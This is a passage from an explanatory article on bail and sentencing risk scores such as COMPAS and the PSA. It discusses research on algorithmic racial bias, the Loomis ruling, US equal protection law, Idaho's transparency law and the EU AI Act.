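They then tested it with contraction, as they had the risk model, but ranked the released defendants by predicted chance of being jailed instead of predicted risk. The table compares the results with those of the second most lenient fifth of judges, using the most lenient fifth as the baseline.

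| | Extra jailing | Fall in missed court dates |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 6.6 points | 9.9% |
| Imitation model, same extra jailing | 6.6 points | 13.4% |
| Imitation model, same fall in missed dates | 4.7 points | 9.9% |
| Risk model, same extra jailing | 6.6 points | 20.1% |
| Risk model, same fall in missed dates | 2.8 points | 9.9% |

The model that copied the judges did better than the judges themselves. It saved half as many jail places as the risk model, or achieved about a third of the risk model's additional reduction in missed court dates.

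The likely explanation is that the model learns only a judge's general habits, such as jailing people who have missed court several times. It leaves out influences particular to one hearing, such as the defendant's manner or the judge's mood. If those influences had usually been good reasons for a decision, leaving them out would have made the results worse.

Some of the gain could have come from pooling many judges, just as a majority vote of 20 survey-takers predicted reoffending better than the average participant. To check, the researchers trained a separate model on each judge who had heard at least 5,000 cases, and each model still outperformed the actual judges. An imitation model also beat the judges in the national data on felony defendants.

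The particulars of a case sometimes improve a judge's decision. In the mid-Atlantic city where Angelova and colleagues studied overrides, the best tenth of judges did better than a model of their own decisions.

The imitation model did worse than the risk model because it also copied the judges' consistent mistakes. Judges treated some high-risk defendants as low-risk, predictably enough for the model to learn the pattern. Averaging can remove errors that vary from case to case, but not errors that judges make in the same direction every time.

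Racial bias can be that kind of error. Suppose a white defendant and a Black defendant each have a 30 percent risk. Three judges estimate the risk, and all three add 5 percentage points for the Black defendant.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White defendant | 20% | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Black defendant | 25% | 35% | 45% | 35% |

If the judges jail anyone they rate above 33 percent, one of the three will jail the white defendant and two will jail the Black defendant. A model that uses the average of their ratings will always release the white defendant and jail the Black one, which is consistent but makes the racial gap larger. If the cut-off is 42 percent, one judge will jail the Black defendant and none will jail the white one, while the model will release both. Averaging can therefore widen or close a gap that comes from shared bias, depending on the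 cut-off.

Kleinberg and colleagues did not give their model race as an input, so it could copy racial bias only through other inputs that differ by race. Their comparison shows that the model, although it copied the judges, was better than they were at choosing whom to jail. It does not show that the model treated equally risky Black and white defendants more equally. A model can also be less fair than the ratings it copies. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai seem to have trained a regression on COMPAS's own ratings, and its results had a wider racial gap than those ratings did.

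### When biased judges make a group look safer

Past decisions also affect a model that predicts misconduct, because the record of conduct after release covers only the defendants whom judges chose to release. Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, prove that when judges are prejudiced against a group, a model trained on that record can favor the group.

Suppose 1,000 white defendants and 1,000 Black defendants all have the same criminal record. Judges can tell from the hearing that, in each group, 400 people have a 10 percent risk of misconduct, 300 have a 30 percent risk and 300 have a 50 percent risk, for an average of 28 percent. The judges release white defendants with a risk of 10 or 30 percent, but only Black defendants with a risk of 10 percent.

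A developer who can't see what happened at the hearings could train a model on these cases in several ways, using race and criminal record as inputs.

| What the model predicts | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Misconduct, using only people the judges released | 19% | 10% |
| The judges' decision to jail | 30% | 60% |
| Misconduct, assuming everyone in jail would have committed it | 43% | 64% |

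The model rates Black defendants as safer than white defendants because it is trained only on released people, and the judges released only the safest Black defendants. If the judges had treated both races alike, the model would have estimated a 19 percent risk for each. The more biased the judges are against a group, the more the model favors it, which Rambachan and Roth call *bias reversal*. Leniency has the opposite effect. If the judges had released all the Black defendants, the model would have put their risk at 28 percent, compared with 19 percent for white defendants.

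A model reproduces the judges' bias if it copies their decisions, or if its developer fills in the missing outcomes by assuming that everyone they jailed would have broken the terms of release. Data from the same judges and cases can therefore produce a model that favors Black defendants or one that penalizes them.

Bias reversal doesn't make a model fair. In the example, the two groups are equally risky, but the model underestimates the risk by 18 points for Black defendants and by 9 for white defendants. A court that relied on it could jail white defendants while releasing Black defendants who were just as risky.

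Rambachan and Roth illustrate their result with records of New York City police stops from 2008 to 2013, which include more than 350,000 searches. They deleted some searches to imitate police with different degrees of bias. As the simulated bias against Black people increased, a model trained to predict contraband placed fewer Black people in the riskier half, while a model trained to predict whether police would search someone placed more Black people there.

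Bias reversal occurs only under certain conditions. The judges must know something useful that the records leave out. If their extra information is mostly noise, as the New York imitation model suggests, the people they release will be no safer than their records indicate, and the effect will be small. The outcome must also be accurately recorded, which is doubtful for arrests. The model in the basic result also uses race as an input. Without race, the effect can go in either direction, depending on how the other inputs are related to race.

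The theory also assumes that judges hold one group to a stricter standard. The results could be different if judges rely on stereotypes, or if their impressions of one group are less precise, which Arnold and colleagues found among New York judges.

The New York figures are consistent with some reversal. The misconduct rate among released white defendants was 8 points below the estimated average risk for all white defendants. For Black defendants, the gap was about 10 points. Data on released defendants therefore understated risk by slightly more for Black defendants, although a model can correct for the part of this that comes from recorded facts. Reversal may have reduced the unwarranted disparity of the model Arnold and colleagues tested, but that disparity was still not below the judges'.

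### Biased programmers and biased data

Developers have their own prejudices, separate from those of the judges in the data. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) tested whether such prejudices end up in the code. They recruited about 400 machine-learning engineers, most from a university bootcamp and the rest freelancers.

Every engineer had to write a program that predicts people's math test scores from biographical facts on a job application. The programs made 8.2 million predictions about 20,000 people. The researchers knew each person's actual score, so the experiment avoided the missing outcomes that complicate studies of bail.

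The researchers randomly divided the engineers into four groups.

| Group | Training data | Other help |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Unrepresentative | None |
| Better data | Representative | None |
| Reminder | Unrepresentative | A reminder that algorithms can be biased |
| Reminder and guidance | Unrepresentative | The reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on correcting for unrepresentative data |

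Columbia Business School's summary of *Biased Programmers?* describes the unrepresentative data as a sample of people who fit common expectations about who is good at math. An engineer with no prejudice could learn a stereotype from such a sample.

Biased predictions came mainly from the data. Engineers with representative data wrote less biased programs. About a third of that benefit came from effort, because these engineers worked longer and responded more to financial and other incentives.

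The engineers' own characteristics mattered less. The researchers gave them an implicit association test meant to detect unconscious links between gender and careers. They also had each program rate pairs of applicants who were identical except for gender. They found no evidence that women, members of minorities or engineers with low scores for implicit bias wrote less biased code.

The researchers also found that averaging predictions from men's and women's programs improved accuracy, even though the women's programs were no less biased. Two male engineers tended to make similar errors, so averaging their predictions left much of the error in place. For example, if two men's programs both rate an applicant 6 points too high, their average is also 6 points too high. If a woman's program rates the same applicant 2 points too low, averaging it with one of the men's programs reduces the error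 to 2 points.

The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. The technical guidance reduced bias when engineers understood it, but most did not follow it. Overall, engineers given the guidance wrote worse programs than those who got only the reminder.

These results are evidence against the idea that a program simply inherits its author's prejudice. They don't fully test whether a model is fairer than its designers would be, because the engineers did not rate the applicants themselves. Only about 5 percent of the engineers were Black or Latino, so the experiment provides little evidence about programmers from those groups. A null result on the association test could also mean that the test measures prejudice poorly.

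The engineers also had less freedom than the developers of a risk score, because the researchers had already chosen the outcome, the available facts and the training data. In a court system, people make those choices too, and someone who picks an unrepresentative set of cases can bias the model before any programmer starts work.

### Values inside the model

Even an unprejudiced developer has to make choices that the evidence can't settle. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists make value judgments whenever they accept a hypothesis, because how sure they need to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The formula for a detention cut-off follows the same reasoning, which is called the argument from *inductive risk*.

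Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied that scientists don't have to accept or reject anything. They can report a probability and let others decide what to do. That seems to describe a risk score well, since the developers report a 45 percent chance of arrest and a judge decides whether that risk justifies jail.

In 2000 Heather Douglas answered that similar judgments arise much earlier in research. In studies of whether the chemical dioxin causes cancer in rats, pathologists had to classify ambiguous slides of liver tissue. Dioxin looked more dangerous if they counted the doubtful slides as tumors than if they left them out.

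Developers of risk scores also have to decide how to interpret ambiguous data. Suppose a database shows no out-of-state criminal record for some defendants, either because they have none or because the other state never sent it. Treating the gap as a clean record will understate some people's risk, while treating it as a probable conviction will overstate the risk of others. Either choice changes the probability the judge sees, and to choose sensibly, the developer needs a view about which error is worse.

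In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson applies this line of argument to machine learning. She holds that values enter through the computation itself, as well as through the data and the final decision. Her main example is algorithms that predict reoffending, and she reads the disputes over their fairness as arguments about inductive risk.

The argument shows that no risk score is neutral, but it doesn't rule out a score that is fairer than its designers. People's principles are often better than their conduct. A developer may sincerely believe that race should not affect bail and still feel more afraid of a Black stranger than a white one. She can act on that belief when she writes a general rule, but her fear would influence her more if she were deciding a case face to face.

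A score can also meet a standard its designers never aimed for. Northpointe defended COMPAS on the grounds that it had predictive parity. If base rates and false negative rates had also been equal across groups, false positive rates would have been equal too, whether or not the company had aimed for that.

### Choosing among equally accurate models

Johnson's argument also relies on *underdetermination*, which means that the same evidence can support several conflicting conclusions. In machine learning, it often appears as the equally accurate models that Cofone and Khern-am-nuai point to.

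Two models can be equally accurate overall but differ in who bears their errors. Suppose a court can flag 200 people as high risk, and the first 100 are obvious choices. For the other 100 places, the developer can flag either people with two recent missed court dates or people with a recent drug conviction. Each group has 100 people, with no overlap, and in each group 40 percent of people of each race will be arrested again. The people who missed court are 70 percent white, and those with drug convictions are 70 percent Black.

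| Among the second 100 flags | Missed court dates | Drug convictions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 40 | 40 |
| Needless flags, white defendants | 42 | 18 |
| Needless flags, Black defendants | 18 | 42 |

The two models are indistinguishable on an accuracy test, but one wrongly flags more than twice as many Black defendants as the other. A developer who checks only accuracy might adopt either one without knowing the other exists.

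Real data can support a great many alternative models. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched for small decision trees that could predict the bail decisions of 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. They found 1,188 trees that performed about equally well for one magistrate, and only seven for another. Such trees can rely on quite different facts. The study predicted magistrates' decisions rather than defendants' behavior, but a developer can run the same kind of search for models that predict rearrest.

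The racial limits on the New York model, which barely increased missed court dates, give some idea of how much room there may be.

Even with a wider search for models, the usual measures of fairness will conflict because base rates differ between groups. The models are also equally accurate only at predicting the recorded outcome. If police arrest too many Black people for drugs, the rule based on drug convictions may be worse at predicting crime even though it predicts arrests as well as the other models do.

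In the example, the choice between the models decides what happens to 200 people. If the developer flags missed court dates to reduce the number of Black defendants wrongly flagged, someone who missed court twice can object that people with drug convictions were just as risky. The developer can't answer that objection by citing accuracy and has to defend a view about fairness. This is one place where designers' values can make a model more or less fair with almost no loss of accuracy.

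### Prediction as a mirror of the past

The legal scholar Sandra Mayson thinks that focusing on a model's designers misses the main problem. In *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), she argues that all prediction assumes the future will resemble the past. If police arrested Black people more often in the past, an accurate prediction of arrest will rate them as riskier, whoever makes it and whatever they intend.

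This applies to judges too, because a judge who has watched defendants return to court for 20 years predicts from past arrests, using memory instead of a database. Mayson argues that replacing algorithms with judges' own predictions would "discard the precise mirror for the cloudy one", so the inequality would remain but be harder to see.

Mayson is also skeptical of removing inputs related to race or adjusting results to make them equal across racial groups. She argues that if nobody knows how often each group really offends, an adjustment may produce figures that match neither the records nor reality. She wants courts to specify which risks matter and stop predicting any they can't measure without racial distortion. When courts can measure a risk reliably, she wants them to respond with support whenever possible, so a high score might lead to help with transport or treatment instead of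 jail.

Mayson's argument is strong against anyone who blames algorithms for a problem that judges share. It is less convincing when she says there is every reason to expect as much racial inequality from judges' predictions as from algorithms. The New York judges and the model tested on their cases had quite different unwarranted disparities, although the cases came from the same unequal city, so an unequal past does not determine the size of the gap in predictions. Arnold and colleagues also removed a racial gap in scores by adjusting the inputs, though Mayson could object that the misconduct records they relied on are distorted.

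### Inspecting a formula and inspecting a judge

Supporters of algorithms often answer sceptics by pointing out that people can inspect and correct a formula. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors*, accept that the way people use algorithms today can increase the risk of discrimination. But building an algorithm requires people to be far more specific than they usually are when they decide themselves, which gives outsiders more to examine.

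The simplest check is to change one fact and run the formula again, as Cowgill and colleagues did when they switched applicants' gender. Anyone can do the same with the PSA, such as by changing the age of the invented shoplifting defendant to see exactly what it contributes to his score. Nobody can run this test on a judge, who would have to forget the hearing and hold it again with a defendant of another race.

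Manchanda and colleagues add that researchers can test a formula on huge numbers of cases, but can't know what one judge would have decided in all of them. They also think formulas are easier to fix. A county that finds its score gives too much weight to a factor can change that weight for every later defendant, while persuading each judge to make the same change would be much harder.

Their own study suggests that researchers can also inspect judges to some extent. It covered 22,361 cases from 2020 to 2025 in which a magistrate decided whether to require bail or release someone on a personal bond, which requires no upfront payment. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, a small decision tree matched at least 85 percent of the decisions.

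That figure overstates how predictable the magistrates were. It leaves out the roughly 18 percent of cases that none of the best trees for the magistrate who decided them could predict. Magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5 percent of all cases, so always guessing "refused" would have been right that often. On a measure that gives equal weight to granting and refusing a bond, the trees described in detail scored between 75 and 93 percent.

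The trees still revealed differences that would be hard to spot by watching hearings. The defendant's age helped predict every magistrate's decisions, and whether the defendant was African American was among the 15 most useful predictors for 12 of them. This is a reason to look more closely at those 12 magistrates, but it doesn't prove prejudice, because race may be correlated with something they heard in court.

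The magistrates also disagreed with one another. In similar cases, the same magistrate made the same decision 76 percent of the time, while two different magistrates agreed only about 55 percent of the time. Some of that difference may come from a few magistrates being much stricter than others, but a defendant's chance of release still depended heavily on who was on duty. A single formula would remove that source of unfairness, even if its designers were no fairer than the magistrates.

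It could also remove distinctions that matter. Manchanda and colleagues read the files in 100 of the cases that the trees could not predict. Some contained clerical errors or concerned charges in other counties, but others involved details that the database left out. Two men accused of assaulting a family member looked much the same in the data. The one who had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle got a personal bond, while the one who had repeatedly punched his wife and hit their three-month-old child did not. A formula limited to the database would have treated them alike and could still have passed a test of consistency.

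Inspecting a model also requires access to it. The owner of COMPAS discloses little about the formula, so outsiders can do little more than compare its scores with later arrests.

Auditors then have to decide what counts as a fault. A more detailed audit of COMPAS would not have settled the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe, because it could not have shown which side's standard of fairness was right. Auditors therefore make value judgments, as a model's designers do.

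Auditors and courts can at least make different choices from a model's designers. An auditor can apply a standard that the designers reject, and a court can require a new version that meets it. Huq (2019), in *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice*, proposes judging an algorithm by its long-term effects on racial stratification, meaning the unequal positions of racial groups. Under that test, a formula with equal error rates could fail if the detentions it recommended cost many Black families their income, and one with unequal error rates could pass if courts used high scores to offer help that kept people in work.

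## Who may make and check these choices

Several institutions share the choices that go into a risk score and its use. Companies such as Northpointe and foundations such as Arnold Ventures decide, or pay others to decide, what a score predicts and which facts count. County teams write the tables that turn scores into advice. Legislatures decide whether judges must consider the score. By 2016, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk assessment at sentencing, according to the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Ohio told its corrections department to choose a single instrument for several purposes, including sentencing.

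Courts can also end up using an instrument for a purpose it wasn't designed for. Wisconsin's corrections department chose COMPAS in 2012 for its own officers to use in planning supervision and treatment. The results then went into the presentence reports that judges read. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) points out that the developer has said he didn't design COMPAS for sentencing.

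### State v. Loomis

Prosecutors said Eric Loomis drove the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to fleeing an officer and driving a car without the owner's consent, but the plea agreement let the judge take the shooting charges into account. His presentence report included COMPAS charts that put him at high risk of pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk tools, which he said "suggest that you're extremely high risk to re-offend". He sentenced Loomis to six years in confinement and five under supervision.

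Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that the use of the score had violated his right to due process, meaning fair legal procedure, in three ways.

Loomis first objected that the score was secret. Defendants have a right to accurate information at sentencing, and he could not check the score's accuracy because Northpointe treats the weights as a trade secret. The court replied that he had seen the same report as the judge. The report listed 21 questions and answers, including his 12 past arrests, and he could have corrected any mistakes. That protects a defendant against clerical errors but not against a bad formula. If Loomis had had only eight arrests, he could have proved it, but neither he nor the judge could have said whether the correction would lower his score. A lawyer could quickly work out how such a correction would affect a PSA score by using the PSA's point table.

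Loomis also argued that using COMPAS violated his right to an individual sentence, because it only compares a defendant with similar people. The court agreed that scores describe groups. Wisconsin's corrections department warns that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and failures on supervision will get a medium or high score for violence, even with no violent offense on record. The department expects its staff to disagree with the score in about 10 percent of cases. The court decided that a sentence is still individual if the score is only one consideration among several. This seems reasonable, since a judge who calls a defendant dangerous also draws on experience with other people.

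The third objection was that COMPAS takes sex into account. Loomis believed that it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said that it ranked men against men and women against women. The court did not settle which was right, but accepted the use of sex either way, because men reoffend more often and a tool that ignored this would misjudge both sexes.

But the two methods have opposite effects. Suppose a man and a woman give identical answers, and those answers look riskier than 60 percent of men's and 80 percent of women's. If the state was right, he scores 7 out of 10 and she scores 9, although she is probably less likely to reoffend. Loomis would have scored lower when ranked against other men than when ranked against everyone. The court's argument about accuracy therefore fits the method Loomis described much better than the one the state described.

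The court unanimously upheld the sentence. It held that judges may consider a COMPAS score, but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence to give. The score also may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely in the community. Judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. They may use scores to set conditions of supervision and to divert low-risk people from prison.

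These rules are hard to reconcile. If two burglars are heading for prison and a low score diverts one of them, the use of scores has helped determine that the other one goes. The rules are also hard to enforce. The judge said afterwards that he would have given Loomis the same sentence without the score, and the Supreme Court accepted this. Other judges could sincerely say the same even if a score had influenced them. Kentucky's judges changed their bail decisions in response to a recommendation that contained no new information about risk.

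The court also required any presentence report with a COMPAS score to list the limits on its use and warn the judge that:

- the developer has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how COMPAS weighs facts and calculates scores;
- scores can identify high-risk groups, but not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
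- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and instruments need regular updating as populations change;
- the developers intended COMPAS for corrections decisions, not sentencing.

The warning about minority offenders draws partly on ProPublica's analysis, published seven weeks earlier. The warning gives judges a reason to worry but no guidance on what to do. In Broward County, COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race, so a judge who responded by lowering every Black defendant's score would have made the predictions of rearrest worse.

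Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a serious problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers, but had refused a brief from Northpointe. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, according to Wikipedia's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, so the ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts.

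### Equal protection

Loomis did not claim that COMPAS violated the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, so the Wisconsin court did not decide whether it did. The clause limits how states may use sex and, far more strictly, how they may use race.

Loomis did cite an equal protection case about sex, *Craig v. Boren* (1976), in which the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. Oklahoma had shown that police arrested about 2 percent of young men for drunk driving, compared with 0.18 percent of young women. The Court held that this generalization was too loose to justify treating all young men differently. A state may treat men and women differently only if doing so substantially serves an important goal.

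Supporters of using sex in a risk score can argue that the practice meets this test, because a score that ignores sex leads courts to overestimate women's risk and restrict them needlessly. A man who scores higher than a woman with the same record can reply that he is in the same position as the young men in Oklahoma.

A state that classifies people by race has to satisfy strict scrutiny, which requires it to show a compelling purpose and use race no more than that purpose requires. An input that raised a defendant's score for being Black would almost certainly fail that test. *Buck v. Davis* (2017) reviewed a Texas death sentence imposed after a psychologist told the jury that being Black made a person statistically more likely to be violent. The ruling was based on the defense lawyer's mistake in calling that witness, but the Supreme Court also said that a state plainly could not argue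 that a defendant was dangerous because of his race.

Courts apply the same test when race is used to help Black defendants. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Court struck down race-conscious college admissions, partly because the universities' aims were too vague for a court to measure. It still allowed race-conscious remedies for specific past discrimination that broke the law. A county with a detention cut-off of 55 percent for one racial group and 35 percent for another would therefore probably have to show what unlawful discrimination it was correcting. The adjusted inputs that Arnold and colleagues tested have the same legal weakness, because a defendant's race changes the score. Yang and Dobbie's method is easier to defend because it uses race only to set the weights and gives people with identical records the same score, but its legality is unsettled.

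A defendant would find it much harder to challenge a score that leaves out race but still produces a large racial gap. *Washington v. Davis* (1976) requires proof that officials intended to discriminate, not just an unequal result. *Griggs*, the case behind the idea of unwarranted disparity, interpreted an employment statute rather than the Constitution. The figures in the study of New York's judges, even if all were proved, would not alone show a constitutional violation.

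Equal protection law can block a remedy for a racial gap more easily than the gap itself. It doesn't prevent courts from measuring the gap, and it is less restrictive of rules that apply to everyone, such as requiring both a serious charge and a high risk score before detention.

### Open formulas and Idaho's disclosure law

Anyone can recalculate a PSA score because the formula is published, but the formula alone doesn't show whether the scores predict well or treat groups fairly. ProPublica could test COMPAS without knowing its weights because it had data on people's scores and later arrests. In WitnessLA, the sponsor of an Idaho disclosure bill objected that Arnold Ventures had used its own vendor to check the PSA for racial bias, whereas independent reporters had tested COMPAS.

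In 2019, Idaho became the first state to pass a law specifically on the transparency of pretrial risk scores, according to EPIC's *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019). Under the Idaho Statutes' *Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* (2019), the public can inspect and test the data and records that developers used to build or validate a tool. Defendants can see every calculation behind their own scores, and developers can't refuse by claiming a trade secret. The law would not have helped someone in Loomis's position, because it applies only to scores for bail and release conditions.

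The original version, the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118* (2019), defined an algorithm as "free of bias" if tests showed that it predicted successfully at the same rate for protected classes as for everyone else. The sponsor explained in Law360's *The Criminal Justice System's Algorithms Need Transparency* that developers would have had to prove this before a court used their instrument. The final law dropped the requirement.

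That requirement might have achieved little, because COMPAS came close to meeting it. In ProPublica's figures, its predictions were correct for roughly 64 percent of Black defendants and 67 percent of white defendants, despite the large gap between the two groups' false positive rates.

Idaho tightened its rules again in 2025. Under the Idaho Supreme Court's *In Re Approval of Pre-Trial Risk Assessment Tools* (2024), the state's courts may consider only the PSA and a similar instrument from Virginia. To stay in use, each tool needs a local validation study by January 2030 and every five years after that. HRDAG says such local checks are rare in the United States.

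The order sets no minimum accuracy for an instrument and requires no comparison between racial groups. Small counties may have too few cases for a useful test. Bannock County planned to validate the PSA with its first 18 months of data. If a county released 500 people a year and 3 percent were rearrested for a violent crime, it would have about 22 such arrests in 18 months. That is too few to show whether the violence flag works equally well for different groups, so counties would need to pool their records.

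### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act regulates systems according to their purpose. It bans systems that use only personality traits or profiling (automated analysis of personal data to evaluate a person) to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The ban doesn't cover systems that support a human assessment based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. The Act classes these as "high-risk", as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains, and allows them under certain conditions.

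Under the EU's AI Act, police may not use software to single out a man as a likely burglar from his age, neighborhood and temperament alone. Once they have arrested him on reasonable suspicion, a score can inform decisions about him. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify reoffending scores for criminal courts, probation officers and prisons as high-risk. The Act exempts some systems that do only minor or preparatory work, but court risk scores can't qualify because they profile people. They remain high-risk even when a judge makes the final decision.

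The high-risk category also includes systems that help judges research facts and law or apply the law to a case. The draft guidelines include software that drafts judgments or suggests how precedents apply to the facts, but exclude ordinary search engines and transcription software. Classification depends on the provider's intended purpose, so it is less clear whether the category covers a general-purpose chatbot when a judge asks it about a bail decision.

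The ban has applied since February 2, 2025. The requirements for these high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027. Systems already in use by then must comply only if their design changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A court could therefore keep using an existing score for more than three years without meeting the new requirements.

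Other laws still apply in the meantime. The Dutch justice ministry told the probation service to fix or stop using OxRec, a reoffending score which the service used about 44,000 times a year. An investigation had found outdated data, breaches of privacy law, a risk of discrimination, and that OxRec misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases. That error rate alone is not enough to judge OxRec by, since COMPAS was wrong about roughly a third of people in Broward County. The outdated data are a clearer fault, which regular validation could have caught.

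It is unclear how many American-style instruments the Act would cover, because it applies to AI systems, and a checklist that a clerk can add up by hand may not count as one.

The 2026 regulation also lets organizations that use high-risk systems, as well as those that build them, process sensitive data such as ethnic origin when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Without such data, a court can't compare error rates between ethnic groups.

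### The case for abandoning risk scores

Many American civil rights groups want courts to stop using pretrial scores. *Pretrial Risk Assessments*, a statement from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights signed by 119 organizations, calls for an end to money bail and for the release of most defendants without a risk score. The signatories argue that scores carry the racial inequality of past policing into new decisions and make those decisions look impartial when they are not. They also point out that no algorithm can determine how much risk justifies detention, because that is a political judgment.

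The Pretrial Justice Institute once supported risk scores, but in 2020 it concluded that they could no longer be part of a fair pretrial system because the data behind them reflected structural racism. HRDAG cites a 2018 survey in which more than 80 percent of public defenders said that the instruments worsened racial disparities. The survey recorded lawyers' opinions and did not measure the disparities.

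Defenders of risk scores usually reply that without them, judges decide alone. Judges also learn from a history of unequal policing, and New York's judges released white defendants more often than equally risky Black defendants. In the mid-Atlantic city where researchers measured overrides, 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. The case for scores is weaker on race than on accuracy, because the machine-learning model tested on New York's cases had a larger unwarranted racial disparity than the judges did.

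The reply also leaves out part of what the civil rights groups want. Besides removing the score, they want a prompt hearing with a defense lawyer, at which prosecutors must prove a specific danger or risk of flight by clear and convincing evidence. If that standard meant a 75 percent chance, even the highest new-arrest score in Tuolumne County's table, at 53 percent, would fall well short. A score could never justify detention under such a rule, and a court would hardly need one to release nearly everybody.

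Judges might not follow the rule. When Kentucky's 2011 law recommended release without money bail, judges often overrode the recommendation, which they could do with two words. A stronger standard of proof and a right to appeal might work better, but nobody has tested that combination against a risk score in a trial like Dane County's.

The R Street Institute's *10 Practical Ways to Improve State Bail Systems* (2026) argues for keeping risk scores. It recommends that states require a validated score at the earliest bail decision and replace schedules that set bail by the charge. In some places, then, the alternative to a risk score is a crude formula whose only input is the charge. R Street also wants scores revalidated regularly and says that a score should never be the only reason for detaining someone.

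The civil rights groups set stricter conditions for places that insist on using scores. A score could recommend immediate release but never detention, and anyone not recommended for release would get a full hearing. The score would not need to predict arrests. If detention did not fall measurably, the court would have to withdraw the instrument until its developers had fixed it. Dane County's version of the PSA would probably have failed that test, since the trial found no significant effect on days in jail.

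### Judging a score by its effects

Ben Green, whose experiments with Yiling Chen showed that a score can change how people weigh risk, makes a broader version of this demand in his 2026 book, *Algorithmic Realism*. He argues that researchers should judge an algorithm by what happens when people use it, rather than by its accuracy or results on fairness measures.

In an interview with Hendrix (2026) in *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice*, Green traced the idea to a project in Memphis, where his team built a model to predict which properties needed investment. The city had no money to act on the predictions and no staff to maintain the website, which soon stopped working. A county could waste a good risk score in the same way. If the score identifies people who are likely to miss court but the county can't offer them reminders or transport, the judge may have few options besides release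 and jail.

The evidence from courts supports Green's main point, because accurate scores have often changed outcomes very little. But measuring effects can take years, and a court has to decide whether to adopt a score before it has those results. The Dane County trial began in 2017, and its final report appeared in 2024. Someone also has to decide which effects matter. To find out whether a score has led to more needless detention of Black defendants, researchers still need to estimate each group's false positive rate.

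### A check for each choice

Different choices need different checks, and each check has a blind spot.

| Choice | Check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Publish the definition, and report missed hearings, violent arrests and other arrests separately | Offenses that police never record |
| Inputs and weights | Publish the formula, and test it on local cases by race and sex | Bias in the arrest records used for the test |
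| Cut-offs and advice | Publish the expected number of needless detentions and preventable offenses at each cut-off | What detained people would have done if released |
| Use by judges | Record every override and its reason, and run a randomized trial | Rare harms, and changes that take years |

A court should report several fairness measures for each group, since publishing only one would let it choose the most flattering. The report should cover the judges' decisions as well as the scores, because judges can override the scores mainly for one group even when the scores treat both groups alike.

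Trials are the most demanding check. Suppose 28 percent of released defendants have a new arrest, and a court hopes a score will cut this to 25 percent. By the standard sample-size formula, a trial would need nearly 7,000 defendants to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. Dane County's full trial had roughly 4,700. Few counties could run a large enough trial alone, but a state could randomize across many at once. Idaho's courts already have to collect local data on the PSA by 2030, and they could learn much more from it if they withheld the score in a random half of cases.
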